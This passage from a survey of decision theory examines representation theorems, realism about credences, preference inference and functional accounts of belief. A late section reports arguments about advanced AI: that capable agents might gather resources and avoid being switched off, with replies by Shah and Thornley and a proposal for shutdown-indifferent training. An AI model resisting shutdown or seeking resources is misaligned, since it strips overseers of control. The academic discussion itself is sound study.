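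This example is a special case of a more general result. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether a machine could learn what people want by watching what they do. They divide an agent into a reward function and a planner. The reward function gives a number to each action in each situation. The planner, which includes all of the agent's reasoning, biases and mistakes, turns a reward function into a policy. The observer sees only the policy. To give the observer every advantage, they suppose it already knows the whole policy, so watching more choices would teach it nothing.

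Every reward function is compatible with every policy, because for any policy there is a planner that produces it whatever the reward function is. For example, a courier that always takes the short path could want its parcels to arrive as late as possible, if its planner ignored what it wanted and always chose the short path.

The obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that could output it, and they show that simplicity doesn't solve the problem. They describe three explanations that fit any policy but are useless as accounts of what the agent wants:

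- The agent wants nothing, and its planner produces the policy regardless.
- The agent gets a reward for doing whatever the policy says to do next, and its planner chooses the action with the greatest immediate reward.
- The agent gets a penalty for doing whatever the policy says to do next, and its planner chooses the action with the greatest immediate penalty.

Any explanation that fits the policy must contain enough information to produce it, since running the planner on the reward function yields the policy. Once a program has the policy, it needs only a few more steps to construct one of the three useless explanations, so these are about as simple as any explanation could be. Simplicity also can't separate a sensible explanation from the version with both the rewards and the planner reversed, because reversing them takes only a short extra instruction.

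These results depend on the language the programs are written in. Someone could devise a language that expressed the true explanation in a single symbol and all the others at enormous length. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language in which steps like reversing a reward function are short, as they are in ordinary programming languages. They also conjecture, and argue informally, that sensible explanations of human behaviour are more complex than the useless ones. One of their reasons is that people disagree about what counts as a mistake. In a study by Slovic and Tversky, participants disagreed about which choices were rational in Allais's problem, and some changed their minds after hearing arguments for one of the answers.

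Representation theorems avoid most of this ambiguity by assuming a planner that maximises expected utility. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an observer who drops this assumption can't recover it from the agent's policy, even with a preference for simple explanations. They call the extra assumptions an observer needs "normative" because these concern what counts as reasonable behaviour. But their argument covers only what an observer can infer from a policy, and an engineer who could examine the courier's program would have other evidence.

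### Different psychologies or different notations?

For a constructivist, all the descriptions in the table summarise the same preferences equally well, and there is no further fact about which is correct. The question is harder for realists, and Elliott distinguishes three positions they could take.

| View | Descriptions equivalent to the standard one |
|---|---|
| Numerical realism | None |
| Scalar realism | Rescaled |
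| Structural realism | Rescaled, Maurice's, multiplicative |
| Constructivism | All of them |

According to numerical realism, at most one assignment of numbers can represent an agent's credences correctly. This is a natural way to think about someone who has particular numbers in mind, such as a student filling in a decision table. Elliott thinks that the philosopher Alan Hájek relied on it in a 2008 reply to Zynda. Hájek considered the suggestion that Maurice's numbers are just another convention for the same credences as Leonard's. His answer, which he called "flat-footed", was that the laws of probability define probabilism, and that a measure that doesn't add up properly isn't a probability function. If probabilists want to allow transformed numbers and rules, he said, they should state their view that way.

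Elliott agrees that Maurice's function isn't a probability function, but denies that this settles anything about Maurice's credences. The laws of probability apply to functions, and credences aren't functions. Elliott suspects that credences are patterns of connections between brain cells. On this reading, probabilism requires that some probability function accurately represent a rational agent's credences. A non-probabilistic function could represent the same credences equally well. Hájek's conclusion would follow only if credences had a single correct numerical representation.

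Scalar realists allow the rescaled description. Changing the zero point or unit of utility never changes an agent's preferences, so both are treated as conventional. Multiplying all the credences by 10, while leaving everything else alone, never changes preferences either, so by the same argument the size of the credences should be conventional and only their ratios should matter. But replacing 0.7 and 0.3 with Maurice's 7.3 and 3.7 does change some preferences if nothing else changes, as it did when the long path was worth 6.8. A scalar realist therefore concludes that Leonard and Maurice have different credences.

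Elliott objects that the scalar realist changes only one part of the description, when a change of notation may require changing several. The usual scales of length are additive, but a scientist could record a length of x metres as 10 to the power of x. Rods of 2 and 3 metres would then be recorded as 100 and 1,000, and multiplying these numbers would give 100,000, the number for their combined length of 5 metres.

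The scientist would also have to rewrite the laws of physics. Under Hooke's law, the force needed to stretch a spring is its stiffness multiplied by the distance stretched, so the force is 0 when the distance is 0. On the multiplicative scale that distance has the number 1, and the old formula would wrongly give a force equal to the stiffness for a spring at rest. If the scientist converts forces to the multiplicative scale as well, the correct law is that the number for the force equals the number for the distance raised to the power of the stiffness, though the spring itself has not changed. Elliott thinks that Maurice's subtraction and the powers in the multiplicative description are the same kind of adjustment, and that neither changes the agent's psychology.

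The philosopher James Joyce may hold a view between scalar and structural realism. Elliott reads him as suggesting that stretching and shifting the credences makes no difference. Leonard and Maurice would then count as having the same credences, but the multiplicative courier would not share them. Elliott sees nothing special about stretching and shifting, because the bent scale for length works just as well.

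### A test for equivalent descriptions

A structural realist needs a way to tell whether two descriptions of an agent differ only in notation or describe different mental states. If producing the same preferences were enough to make two descriptions equivalent, structural realism would reduce to constructivism. Elliott's test therefore compares whole decision theories rather than single descriptions. A decision theory here has a formula for the value of an act, a rule that links these values to preferences, and limits on which credences and utilities it allows.

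The test assumes that credences and utilities in expected utility theory are independent causes of an agent's preferences, so the theory allows them to be recombined freely. If one agent has credences c and utilities u, and another has credences c′ and utilities u′, the theory also allows an agent with c and u′ and an agent with c′ and u. An equivalent theory must allow the same swaps.

The next step is to match the credences and utilities in one theory with those in the other. A given old credence must always convert to the same new credence, whichever event it belongs to, and likewise for utilities. Both conversions must be reversible, so that no information is lost.

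Finally, the conversion must preserve preferences for every combination of credences and utilities that the theory allows, not just the courier's actual combination.

The multiplicative theory passes the test. It replaces each credence with 10 raised to the power of that credence and leaves utilities unchanged. If the courier's credence in rain rises to 0.45, the paths are worth 10^5.5 and 10^6 on the multiplicative scale, so the courier switches to the long path. Expected utility theory predicts the same switch, with values of 5.5 and 6. If instead the long path becomes worth 8, the multiplicative values are 10^7 and 10^8, and the courier also switches. The two theories agree in every such case because the multiplicative value of an act is always 10 to the power of its expected utility. Rescaling and Maurice's transformation pass for similar reasons. Any reversible conversion of the credence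 scale will pass if the theorist adds a step to the formula that converts the credences back.

The state-dependent description fails because no fixed rule can convert the old utilities into the new ones. A trip by the long path originally has a utility of 6 whatever the weather, but in the new description it has a utility of 10.5 in dry weather and 3 in rain. A rule that takes only the old utility as its input can't turn 6 into both. Elliott proves that the same problem arises for any two different probability functions. The ratio between their probabilities can't be the same in every state, so any outcome with a utility other than 0 will need different utilities in different states. For a structural realist, then, a courier with a credence of 0.6 in rain has a different psychology from the original courier, although they would make all the same choices.

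The rank-dependent description is harder to interpret because it has a risk function, which expected utility theory lacks. On the standard interpretation, it represents a separate attitude to risk, and expected utility maximisers are the agents for whom it has no effect. The courier with credences of 0.49 and 0.09 then differs from the original in both its credences and its attitude to risk. Elliott also considers a reading on which the credence function and the risk function are two components of what expected utility theory calls credence. On that reading, the courier still has a credence of 0.7 in dry weather, and the new description adds detail about how its mind produces that credence. The number 0.49 describes only one component, so even here it doesn't mean the same as 0.7.

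If Maurice's credences are the same as Leonard's, Zynda's example doesn't show that someone can have coherent preferences without probabilistic credences. Zynda's conclusion still holds on the standard interpretation, because the rank-dependent courier has coherent preferences but its credences in dry weather and rain add up to 0.58 rather than 1. The state-dependent courier raises a different difficulty, because its credences obey the laws of probability but are not the ones given by Savage's theorem.

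The test also applies to the courier that minimises the negative of utility. Elliott's slides include scales of length on which longer objects get lower numbers, and a utility scale can be reversed in the same way. Turning 10 into −10 follows a fixed and reversible rule, and minimising the new numbers always leads to the same choices as maximising the old ones. The minimising courier can therefore count as the original courier in another notation, where a lower number means a stronger desire. Armstrong and Mindermann worry about what happens when someone copies the reversed numbers but not the rule to minimise them. A machine that tried to help the courier by maximising the reversed numbers would choose 0 over −10 and send it out in the rain.

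Passing the test doesn't prove that two descriptions mean the same thing. A theorist might use the negative numbers to describe a courier that hates quick trips and seeks out what it hates. The preferences and the mathematics would be the same as before, so any difference would have to lie in something the theory leaves out. Two of the useless explanations that Armstrong and Mindermann describe are easier to rule out. If the courier's planner ignored its rewards, or if its rewards were determined by its policy, it wouldn't have credences and utilities that could vary independently and jointly produce its preferences.

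### Is only the order of credences real?

Zynda preferred a different response, which he called weak realism. On this view, the only real features of an agent's degrees of belief are those shared by every belief function that could produce the agent's preferences when combined with some kind of utility and some kind of rule. Leonard's and Maurice's numbers don't both add up, but both men are more confident of dry weather than of rain. Zynda concluded that degree of belief is "a purely ordinal notion", which would mean that only the order is real.

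On this approach, preferences may not even settle which events the agent considers more likely. The state-dependent courier has the same preferences as the original one, but it considers rain more likely than dry weather. If its credences are among those that can be combined "in some way" with some utilities, then the order differs between belief functions. A weak realist needs a reason to exclude the courier's credences, and Elliott objects that Zynda's principle doesn't provide one.

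Elliott also rejects the idea that we should look to the properties different scales share. Adding lengths in metres is meaningful because it corresponds to laying rods end to end, even though a multiplicative scale represents the same operation by multiplication. Similarly, there could be facts about how much more confident the courier is of dry weather than of rain, even though different scales express them differently. Elliott is also a realist about both probabilities and utilities, whereas Zynda regarded them as devices for interpreting preferences.

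Other philosophers have defended the priority of comparisons without relying on Zynda's argument. Stefánsson (2016), in *What Is ‘Real’ in Probabilism?*, holds that comparative beliefs, such as being more confident of one thing than another, are psychologically real and that numerical degrees of belief are not. On this view, probabilism is a set of requirements on comparative beliefs. One difficulty is that people also seem to be twice as confident of some things as of others. Stefánsson (2017), in *On the ratio challenge for Comparativism*, argues that at least some versions of the view can explain such claims. Another difficulty is comparing different people's confidence, and Elliott (2022), in *What Is ‘Real’ in Interpersonal Comparisons of Confidence*, argues that Stefánsson's explanation of these comparisons fails.

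### Does the test already assume realism?

Whether two theories match in the way Elliott describes is a mathematical question, so a constructivist could check the proofs and accept them. But a constructivist has no reason to think the answer matters. The requirement that credences and utilities recombine comes from the realist view that they are separate causes. If they only summarise preferences, a description of them only needs to capture the preferences.

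The requirement that the conversion work value by value depends even more heavily on realism, and only this requirement excludes the state-dependent courier. We can keep the multipliers at 1.75 for dry-weather utilities and 0.5 for rainy ones, whatever utilities the courier has. We then convert its credences by dividing each state's probability by that state's multiplier and rescaling the results to add up to 1. A credence in rain of 0.3 becomes 0.6, as before, and a credence of 0.45 becomes about 0.74. With that second converted credence and the utilities in the state-dependent table, the short path is worth about 4.5 and the long path about 4.9, so the courier takes the long path. The original courier would also take it with a credence of 0.45. The agreement holds for any credences and any utilities, so this version of the state-dependent theory allows all the same recombinations as expected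 utility theory and preserves every preference.

The conversion can make equal credences unequal. If the original description gives rain and dry weather equal credence, the new one gives rain about 0.78 and dry weather about 0.22. It also gives the same trip different utilities in different weather. A realist will regard this as a serious defect, because converting lengths from one scale to another never makes two equal rods unequal. But this objection depends on there being a fact about whether the courier is equally confident of two events, beyond the pattern of its preferences. A constructivist denies that there is such a fact.

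The test also depends on how a theorist pairs the things that have utilities in one theory with those that have them in the other. Expected utility theory assigns utilities to outcomes, while the state-dependent theory assigns them to outcomes in particular states. Elliott pairs both "a long trip in rain" and "a long trip in dry weather" with the single outcome "a long trip". This seems the natural choice, but the formal definition doesn't require it, and in an appendix to the draft paper Elliott admits that artificial pairings could make other theories equivalent. Elliott dismisses such results as curiosities if the pairing makes no sense, so the verdict depends partly on a judgement about which pairings make sense, and the mathematics doesn't provide that judgement.

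Elliott's draft uses the test to clarify what realists are committed to, not to prove constructivists wrong, so none of this is a mistake in the argument. But because the test counts the state-dependent courier as having a different psychology, it implies that two couriers could have all the same preferences even though only one expects rain. A realist who thinks the courier's credence is 0.3 and not 0.6 therefore needs evidence other than the courier's preferences, such as how the courier's internal states respond to the weather.

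## If an agent's choices fit the theory, does it really have those beliefs and desires?

If a courier's preferences satisfy Savage's axioms, a theorist can describe it as having a particular credence in rain, such as 0.3. To conclude that the courier really has that credence, the theorist needs another premise. Zynda identified it by setting out the usual argument for probabilism as three premises:

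1. Rational preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. If an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, a theorist can represent the agent as having credences that obey the laws of probability.
3. If a theorist can represent an agent in this way, the agent really has credences that obey those laws.

One argument that rational agents have credences that obey the laws of probability has three premises. The first, a claim about rationality, is that a rational agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms. Anyone who thinks the common choices in Allais's problem are reasonable will reject it. The second, which Savage and others proved, is that an agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms can be represented as maximising expected utility with credences that obey the laws of probability. The third, which Zynda called the Reality Condition, is that an agent who can be represented as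 having such credences really has them. This is a claim about minds, and the theorems don't support it.

Even the Reality Condition doesn't show that the courier's credence in rain is 0.3, because the state-dependent courier's credences, including its 0.6 in rain, also obey the laws of probability. Meacham and Weisberg therefore discuss a stronger premise, which they take from the philosopher David Christensen and call Representation Accuracy. According to this premise, if a theorem gives an agent unique probabilities and utilities, those numbers describe the agent's actual credences and utilities.

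### The bank machine and Sherlock Holmes

Meacham and Weisberg show that a representation can fit an agent's behaviour perfectly and still be false. Their example is a bank machine, which a theorist can represent as a human teller who never tires of work, even though it isn't one.

In their main example, Sherlock Holmes begins as an expected utility maximiser. A blow to the head then gives him the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty, but leaves his preferences unchanged. Holmes is now confident that a certain plan would endanger Irene Adler, and he very much wants her in danger, yet he still prefers a plan that keeps her safe. A representation theorem uses only his preferences, so it yields the same probabilities and utilities as before the blow. Those probabilities and utilities no longer describe his state of mind, and he no longer maximises expected utility.

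Someone might object that the story is impossible, because if Holmes would still make every choice he used to make, perhaps nothing could make it true that he now thinks like Moriarty. Meacham and Weisberg answer that this objection assumes a law connecting credences, utilities and preferences, which is the kind of extra premise they are asking for. The example won't persuade someone who already accepts such a law, but it shows that the law needs its own defence.

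### Is the bridging premise a discovery or a definition?

Meacham and Weisberg argue that the bridging premise fails whether it is an empirical claim about minds or a stipulation about words.

Human behaviour counts against the boldest empirical claim, that real people satisfy the axioms and that the resulting numbers describe their credences and utilities. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people regularly have intransitive preferences. Many people will also drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer, although both trips save $10. Beliefs interact with emotions, perception and memory as well as preferences. For example, people who know that cockroaches are harmless may still leave the room rather than brush one off a desk.

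A weaker version holds that people approximately satisfy the axioms. Meacham and Weisberg reply that rival theories, including rank-dependent ones, predict human choices better and are no more complicated in kind. The parts of expected utility theory that remain true, such as people's tendency to stake more on what they are more confident of, were already common knowledge.

The most cautious version claims only that if someone's preferences did satisfy the axioms, the theorem's numbers would describe that person's mind. Psychologists have never studied such a person, so they have no evidence for this claim. Meacham and Weisberg compare it to the claim that perfect utilitarians would have no bodily desires. Having no bodily desires is one way to become a perfect utilitarian, but an iron will or a bond of friendship with every sentient being might also be enough.

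A theorist can avoid these difficulties by defining "credence" and "utility" as whatever numbers the theorem yields. The bridging premise is then true by definition, but the theorist still has to show that these quantities are the beliefs and desires people wanted to know about. Only people who satisfy the axioms would have credences and utilities in this sense, and they would automatically maximise expected utility, so the rule could never require anyone to choose differently.

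Most of the evidence against the empirical versions is about humans. An engineer could build a courier whose preferences satisfy the axioms, then inspect its program and find a stored value of 0.3 that changes with the forecast and affects its choices as a credence should. The bridging premise would then have good empirical support for that machine, but the support would come from the inspection, and the premise might be false of another machine with the same preferences.

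Christensen tried to defend probabilism without claiming that preferences always reveal credences. He proposed that if someone is more confident of B than of A, they ought to prefer winning a prize if B is true to winning the same prize if A is true. On this view, someone like Holmes after the blow is possible but irrational. Meacham and Weisberg object that the principle constrains only the order of an agent's degrees of belief. Maurice's numbers come in the same order as Leonard's, so they satisfy the principle too, although they break the laws of probability. A structural realist would reply that the two men have the same credences in different notation, but Christensen's argument would then depend on that view as well as on his principle.

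### The Zen monk

In 2007, the philosophers Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek described a Zen monk who has credences but no preferences. He is confident that the mountain across the valley is Everest and not K2, but he would not bet on it because he is indifferent among all things. Eriksson and Hájek conclude that if such a monk is conceivable, no account can tie the concept of credence to preference.

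Suppose every possible trip has a utility of 6 for the courier. Then both paths have an expected utility of 6 whether its credence in rain is 0.3 or 0.9, and so does any bet we could offer it. We therefore can't infer anything about the courier's credences from its preferences.

Some philosophers reply that nobody could be indifferent to everything, since even a monk would surely prefer an end to suffering over a kick in the shins. Elliott (2019), in *Betting against the Zen Monk*, thinks complete indifference is probably conceivable, but argues that the question hardly matters because agents with preferences can raise the same problem. For example, if a courier ranks only its two paths and prefers the short one, its preferences fit every credence in rain below 0.4.

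Elliott accepts that an agent's actual preferences don't always determine its credences, but he doubts that many people ever thought they did. Savage's theorem was never meant to apply to the monk, because its non-triviality axiom excludes him. In his 1926 essay, Ramsey treated beliefs as causes of preferences and allowed that people could have incoherent beliefs.

Elliott's solution is to consider the preferences an agent would have if its desires were different. He imagines two monks, Zee and Zed, who want nothing but have different credences. The philosopher David Lewis had suggested looking at how an agent's preferences would change with new evidence. That wouldn't distinguish Zee from Zed, because evidence about the weather can't give a preference to someone who doesn't care about any outcome. But suppose Zee's credence in rain is 0.3, Zed's is 0.9, and both acquire the courier's original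 desires while keeping their beliefs. The short path is then worth 7 to Zee and 1 to Zed, and the long path is worth 6 to both, so Zee would take the short path and Zed the long one.

To generalise this, Elliott describes a robot called Robo, with one compartment for beliefs and another for desires. Its engineers built it to follow a decision theory much like expected utility theory. An observer holds the belief compartment in one state, runs through every state of the desire compartment, and records the resulting preferences. The observer repeats this for every other state of the belief compartment. Some of the records will overlap, since every belief state yields complete indifference when combined with empty desires. But Elliott argues that no two sets of credences should produce the same full record.

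His reason is that if two sets of credences differ about some event, there are desires with which they will lead to different preferences. Suppose one set gives dry weather a credence of 0.7 and the other gives it 0.4, and the robot values a quick trip at 1, a middling trip at 0.7 and a slow trip at 0. With the first set, the robot is indifferent between a certain middling trip and a bet that gives it a quick trip in dry weather and a slow one in rain. With the second, it prefers the middling trip.

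This answers Eriksson and Hájek's general claim, because it ties credences to preferences and still allows for the monk. But it also means that an observer can't find an agent's credences from its choices alone. The observer has to know what would happen if the agent's desires changed and its beliefs stayed the same, so the agent must have some internal state that can stay the same while its desires change. Elliott stipulated that Robo has such a state, and he expects the human brain to fit any decision theory only roughly. Functional accounts of belief develop this approach by adding the agent's evidence and the internal causes of its choices.

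### Credences as interpretations

The philosopher Patrick Maher argued that the bridging premise needs no evidence from psychology. In a 1993 passage quoted by Elliott, he treats credences and utilities as a device for interpreting a person's preferences. It is correct to attribute particular credences and utilities to someone if they belong to an interpretation that makes good enough sense of the person's preferences, and better sense than any rival. On this view, if all of someone's preferences maximise expected utility relative to certain probabilities and utilities, the person has those probabilities and utilities.

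Maher can therefore deny that Holmes's credences and utilities changed, because the old ones still make perfect sense of his preferences and Moriarty's make no sense of them.

Maher's view also avoids much of the objection to stipulated definitions. Maher says that satisfying the axioms is sufficient for having credences, but not necessary. A person with the common preferences in Allais's problem can still have the credences and utilities given by the best available interpretation. They can then fail to maximise expected utility by that interpretation, so the rule to maximise it still applies to them.

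The monk is a harder case, since every set of credences fits his preferences equally well. Maher could say that there is no fact about what the monk believes, but it seems odd that he should lose his opinion about the mountain because he lost his desires. Elliott thinks it is more plausible to use other criteria, such as which beliefs would be reasonable given what the monk has seen. But if evidence can settle what the monk believes, it is hard to see why it should count only when several sets of credences fit someone's preferences equally well. Holmes might have seen overwhelming evidence for what Moriarty believes, and then an interpretation based on his preferences alone would no longer be clearly the best.

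### Behaviourism and mentalism in economics

Many economists avoid the bridging premise by making no claims about minds. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2016) examines a strong defence of this position, the case for "mindless economics" that the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer made in 2008. Gul and Pesendorfer hold that choices are the only evidence for or against an economic theory, and that a theory's content consists entirely of what it implies about choices. Two theories that imply the same choices are therefore the same theory. On this view, an economist who gives the courier a credence of 0.3 doesn't disagree with one who gives it 0.6 with state-dependent utilities.

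Dietrich and List defend mentalism, the view that preferences and beliefs are real phenomena, like electrons, even though nobody can observe them directly. They argue that a science's evidence can grow. Physicists have found ways to detect particles that were once purely theoretical, and economists could likewise start using what people say or how their bodies respond as evidence. Dietrich and List also distinguish the evidence for a theory from its subject matter. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived. Even if choices were the only evidence in economics, its theories could still be about the beliefs and desires behind them.

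Dietrich and List regard the mind as a higher level of description than the brain. They agree with Gul and Pesendorfer that decision theory doesn't reduce to neuroscience, and they don't think economists should turn to studying brains. So a mentalist can say that the courier has a credence in rain without saying which part of its machinery holds it.

Their argument justifies asking what the courier believes, but a mentalist still needs evidence beyond the courier's choices to decide between 0.3 and 0.6.

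### Thoma's argument from coffee

Critics usually object that the behavioural reading can't explain choices as people ordinarily do, by citing a belief and a desire. For example, someone drinks from a mug because they want coffee and believe the mug contains some. Thoma accepts that such explanations are valuable but argues that the behavioural reading serves them better.

The argument depends on a difference between ordinary desires and the preferences in decision theory. In the ordinary explanation, the person simply wants to drink some coffee. In decision theory, an outcome has to include everything that matters to the agent's choice. If the person wouldn't drink the coffee when running late, or when it would leave none for a flatmate, the theorist can't treat drinking coffee as a single outcome. The preference must be for something like drinking coffee in the morning, with time to spare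 and enough left for the flatmate.

If preferences are mental states, the drinker must have had an attitude to this elaborate situation. Thoma finds that implausible for many ordinary choices, including intentional and sensible ones. And the explanation people find satisfying cites the simple desire, not the elaborate preference. Thoma therefore treats preferences as a record of what the person would choose in each situation. An observer can infer simpler desires from that record, such as a liking for coffee and some concern for the flatmate. Treating utilities and probabilities the same way avoids attributing detailed mental states that aren't needed to explain the choices.

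Dietrich and List's objections to Gul and Pesendorfer mostly don't apply to Thoma's argument. Thoma doesn't deny that mental states exist or that other evidence could reveal them, only that the preferences in a decision-theoretic model are mental states. Thoma also concedes to mentalism that theorists must describe an agent's options in a way that fits what the agent believes or perceives about them. So even on the behavioural reading, a theorist needs to know something about how the courier registers its surroundings.

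Maher and Thoma both give preferences priority, but they would disagree about whether a coherent courier really has a credence of 0.3. Maher would say yes, because fitting the courier's preferences makes the attribution correct. For Thoma, the 0.3 summarises a pattern of choices, and we have to infer the courier's beliefs from that pattern.

Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that the best reading depends on what the theory is used for. He prefers the mentalistic reading for describing agents but thinks the behavioural one is indispensable for telling them how to choose. On that reading, the advice is to have coherent preferences, which answers Meacham and Weisberg's worry that a rule true by definition could never require anyone to choose differently.

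### If outcomes can include anything, any behaviour fits

A theorist can explain away almost any apparent failure to maximise expected utility by redescribing what the agent wants. Perhaps the shopper who crosses town for cheap groceries enjoys a 20 per cent discount far more than a discount of less than half a per cent. Meacham and Weisberg object that if utility includes every impulse, bias and habit, it is only "the residue of preference once belief is factored out". The claim that people maximise it is then trivial. Schwarz's defence of habits runs some risk of making the claim trivial in this way.

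The problem is clearest for circular preferences. Suppose the park also has a woodland path, and the courier chooses the long path over the short one, the short path over the woodland one, and the woodland path over the long one. These preferences are intransitive, so no utilities for the three paths can fit them. But a theorist could say that taking the long path when the short one was available is a different outcome from taking it when the woodland path was available. There are then six outcomes instead of three:

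| Paths on offer | Outcome with utility 1 | Outcome with utility 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Long and short | Long, having refused short | Short, having refused long |
| Short and woodland | Short, having refused woodland | Woodland, having refused short |
| Woodland and long | Woodland, having refused long | Long, having refused woodland |

The courier now maximises utility in every choice. The same method works for any pattern of choices, so if theorists can describe outcomes as finely as they like, an agent that maximises some utility function could choose in any way.

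Thoma's condition on describing options doesn't rule out this move. The courier clearly registers which paths are on offer, because its choices depend on them. A better objection is that the theorems require preferences between any two outcomes. The courier would have to rank "long, having refused short" against "woodland, having refused long", but nobody could offer it a choice between those two. So the theorist has made up part of the ranking, which is a serious problem for anyone who thinks preferences are dispositions to choose.

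In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome proposed counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If the courier has no reason to care about having refused the short path, the three paths remain three outcomes and its preferences are circular. With this restriction, the theory rules out some preferences again, but which ones it rules out depends on a judgement about what it is reasonable to care about. Armstrong and Mindermann found that an observer needs similar assumptions to infer an agent's goals from its policy.

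### Coherence arguments about advanced AI

The triviality problem matters in a dispute about advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argued in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) that agents whose choices don't fit expected utility theory waste things they want. Suppose the courier with circular preferences has a ticket for the short path and will pay a penny to exchange any ticket for one it prefers. It pays a penny for the long path, another for the woodland path, and a third for the short path. It now has its original ticket and three fewer pennies.

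Yudkowsky expects strong optimisation to remove this kind of waste, at least where humans could detect it, so highly capable agents would look to us like expected utility maximisers. Many people who worry about AI risk add that a maximiser with the wrong utility function would be dangerous, because gathering resources and avoiding being switched off are useful for almost any goal.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that being an expected utility maximiser doesn't imply having goals of this dangerous kind. An agent following any policy maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to every complete history in which the agent follows that policy and 0 to every other history. A robot that only twitches is therefore an expected utility maximiser, but it has no reason to gather resources. Armstrong and Mindermann's agent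 that gets a reward for following its own policy is built in the same way.

Shah's construction also applies to the example of the wasted pennies. If the courier's utilities are for complete histories, the history in which it pays three pennies and ends up where it began could be the one it ranks highest. It has wasted money only if its utilities are for the path it takes and the money it has left. So Yudkowsky's argument depends on an assumption about what the agent's utilities are for. Shah doesn't conclude that advanced AI will be harmless, since people may have other reasons to build systems that pursue goals in the world.

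The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes an earlier step. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), he argues that no theorem shows that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid choosing something worse than they could have had. The theorems of Savage and of von Neumann and Morgenstern assume the axioms, and neither proves that an agent who breaks one will suffer a loss. Thornley concentrates on the completeness axiom.

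The courier has no preference between the short path and any certain trip worth 6.5 to 7.5. If it has a ticket for a certain trip worth 7.1, it may exchange this for the short path, and then exchange the short path for a certain trip worth 7. It ends up with a trip that it ranks below the one it started with. Thornley points out that the courier can avoid this by never choosing an option that it ranks below one it has already turned down. This rule would make it refuse the second exchange, and would never require it to choose against its preferences.

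A critic could use Shah's construction against Thornley too. If outcomes include what the courier has turned down, some utility function will fit even its choices. Thornley's claim that the courier isn't an expected utility maximiser therefore depends on a coarser description, in which the outcomes are only the trips. That description is also what makes Yudkowsky's prediction interesting, so Thornley can fairly use it against him.

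Yudkowsky's prediction, even if correct, concerns only how capable agents would look from outside. An engineer who expects to find credences and utilities inside such an agent also needs something like the Reality Condition, or a theorem that derives internal structure from competent performance. Thornley's reply leaves designers the option of deliberately building agents with gaps in their preferences. He has proposed training AI systems to have no preference between being shut down earlier and being shut down later, so that they wouldn't give up anything to change when shutdown happens.

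## What do functional accounts of belief and desire require inside the agent?

Functional accounts identify beliefs and desires by their role, so what they require inside the agent depends on what that role includes. If it includes only the agent's choices, almost any mechanism that produces those choices is enough. If it also includes how evidence changes the agent's states and how those states combine, some mechanisms that produce good choices are not enough.

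### Defining two states at once

Defining belief and desire by their roles looks circular at first because they affect choices only together. A theorist therefore can't define either by the behaviour it causes without mentioning the other.

David Lewis solved this problem by defining the states together. Elliott, in *Radical Misinterpretation*, sets out the recipe. The theorist writes down a theory of how beliefs and desires work, then replaces the words for them with variables. A very small theory of the courier would become:

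There are states x and y such that weather reports change x but not y, new orders change y but not x, and x and y together cause the choice of path.

This sentence doesn't mention beliefs or desires. If one pair of states in the courier makes it true, x is the courier's belief about the weather and y is its desire about trips. If no pair fits perfectly, the closest pair counts, provided it is close enough.

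Functionalists disagree about what the full theory should contain.

| Version | What settles an agent's credences | What decision theory contributes | What must be inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference functionalism | Its preferences | The link between credences and preferences | Anything that produces the preferences |
| Interpretationism | The interpretation that makes best sense of its behaviour and evidence | A test of whether an interpretation makes sense of behaviour | Anything that makes such an interpretation work |
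| Causal-role functionalism | Inner states with the right causes and effects | A description of the role | States that evidence changes and that cause action |

### Credences defined by preferences

In *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction*, Elliott (2017) uses the name "preference functionalism" for the view that preferences largely or entirely characterise credences. He counts Ramsey, Savage and Maher among its supporters. A preference functionalist can be a constructivist, who holds that credences are nothing more than patterns of preference, but can also hold that credences are inner states which we identify by the preferences they typically produce.

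Functional accounts of belief and desire rely mainly on decision theory, but Savage's theorem assigns probabilities only to states of the world and combinations of them. The courier gets a credence in rain, but not in "I will take the short path" or "the parcel will arrive within ten minutes", because these depend on its choice. Some philosophers welcome this, since they think agents can't have credences about acts they are still deciding on. Elliott thinks such credences are possible. If so, a preference functionalist who relies on Savage's theorem leaves out part of what the agent believes. Jeffrey's theorem covers acts and outcomes, but it usually doesn't fully determine the probabilities.

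### One role, many mechanisms

Multiple realisation means that different mechanisms can fill the same role. Guala's *Preferences* gives the example of Tony, who once felt sick after eating pepperoni pizza and has refused it three times since. He refused first on a gut feeling, then after remembering the illness and thinking it over, and finally out of habit. An economist can correctly say that Tony had the same preference each time.

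Guala's other examples involve preferences that form a circle. A car buyer who always picks the car that wins on two out of three features (comfort, speed and price) can end up preferring X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. A hiring committee that votes on candidates two at a time can produce the same pattern even if each member's ranking is transitive. Describing the options differently might help the buyer, who is using a mental shortcut, but the committee needs different rules because its voting procedure creates the circle. Guala concludes that preferences are dispositions that depend on beliefs, and that their underlying causes need not be psychological.

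The format of an agent's internal representations can vary as well. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) considers two ways to build a machine that draws conclusions from English sentences. It could apply its rules directly to the English, or it could first translate the sentences into an artificial language that displays their logical form. The second design needs simpler rules but has to translate. Block imagines Martians who behave like us but differ in many such engineering choices, and says it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent.

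### Interpreting Karl

In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines someone who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and must work out from them what Karl believes, what he desires and what his words mean. Lewis uses the case to ask how the physical facts could determine the facts about Karl's mind, rather than how an investigator should discover them. He proposes six principles. Four concern Karl's language, and the other two could apply to an agent that doesn't speak.

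The Rationalization Principle requires an interpretation to give Karl good reasons for what he does. Given the beliefs and desires the interpretation assigns him, the way he moved at a given moment should have the highest expected utility of all the ways he could have moved. Lewis thought this was common sense made more systematic, and called decision theory "the very core of our common-sense theory of persons".

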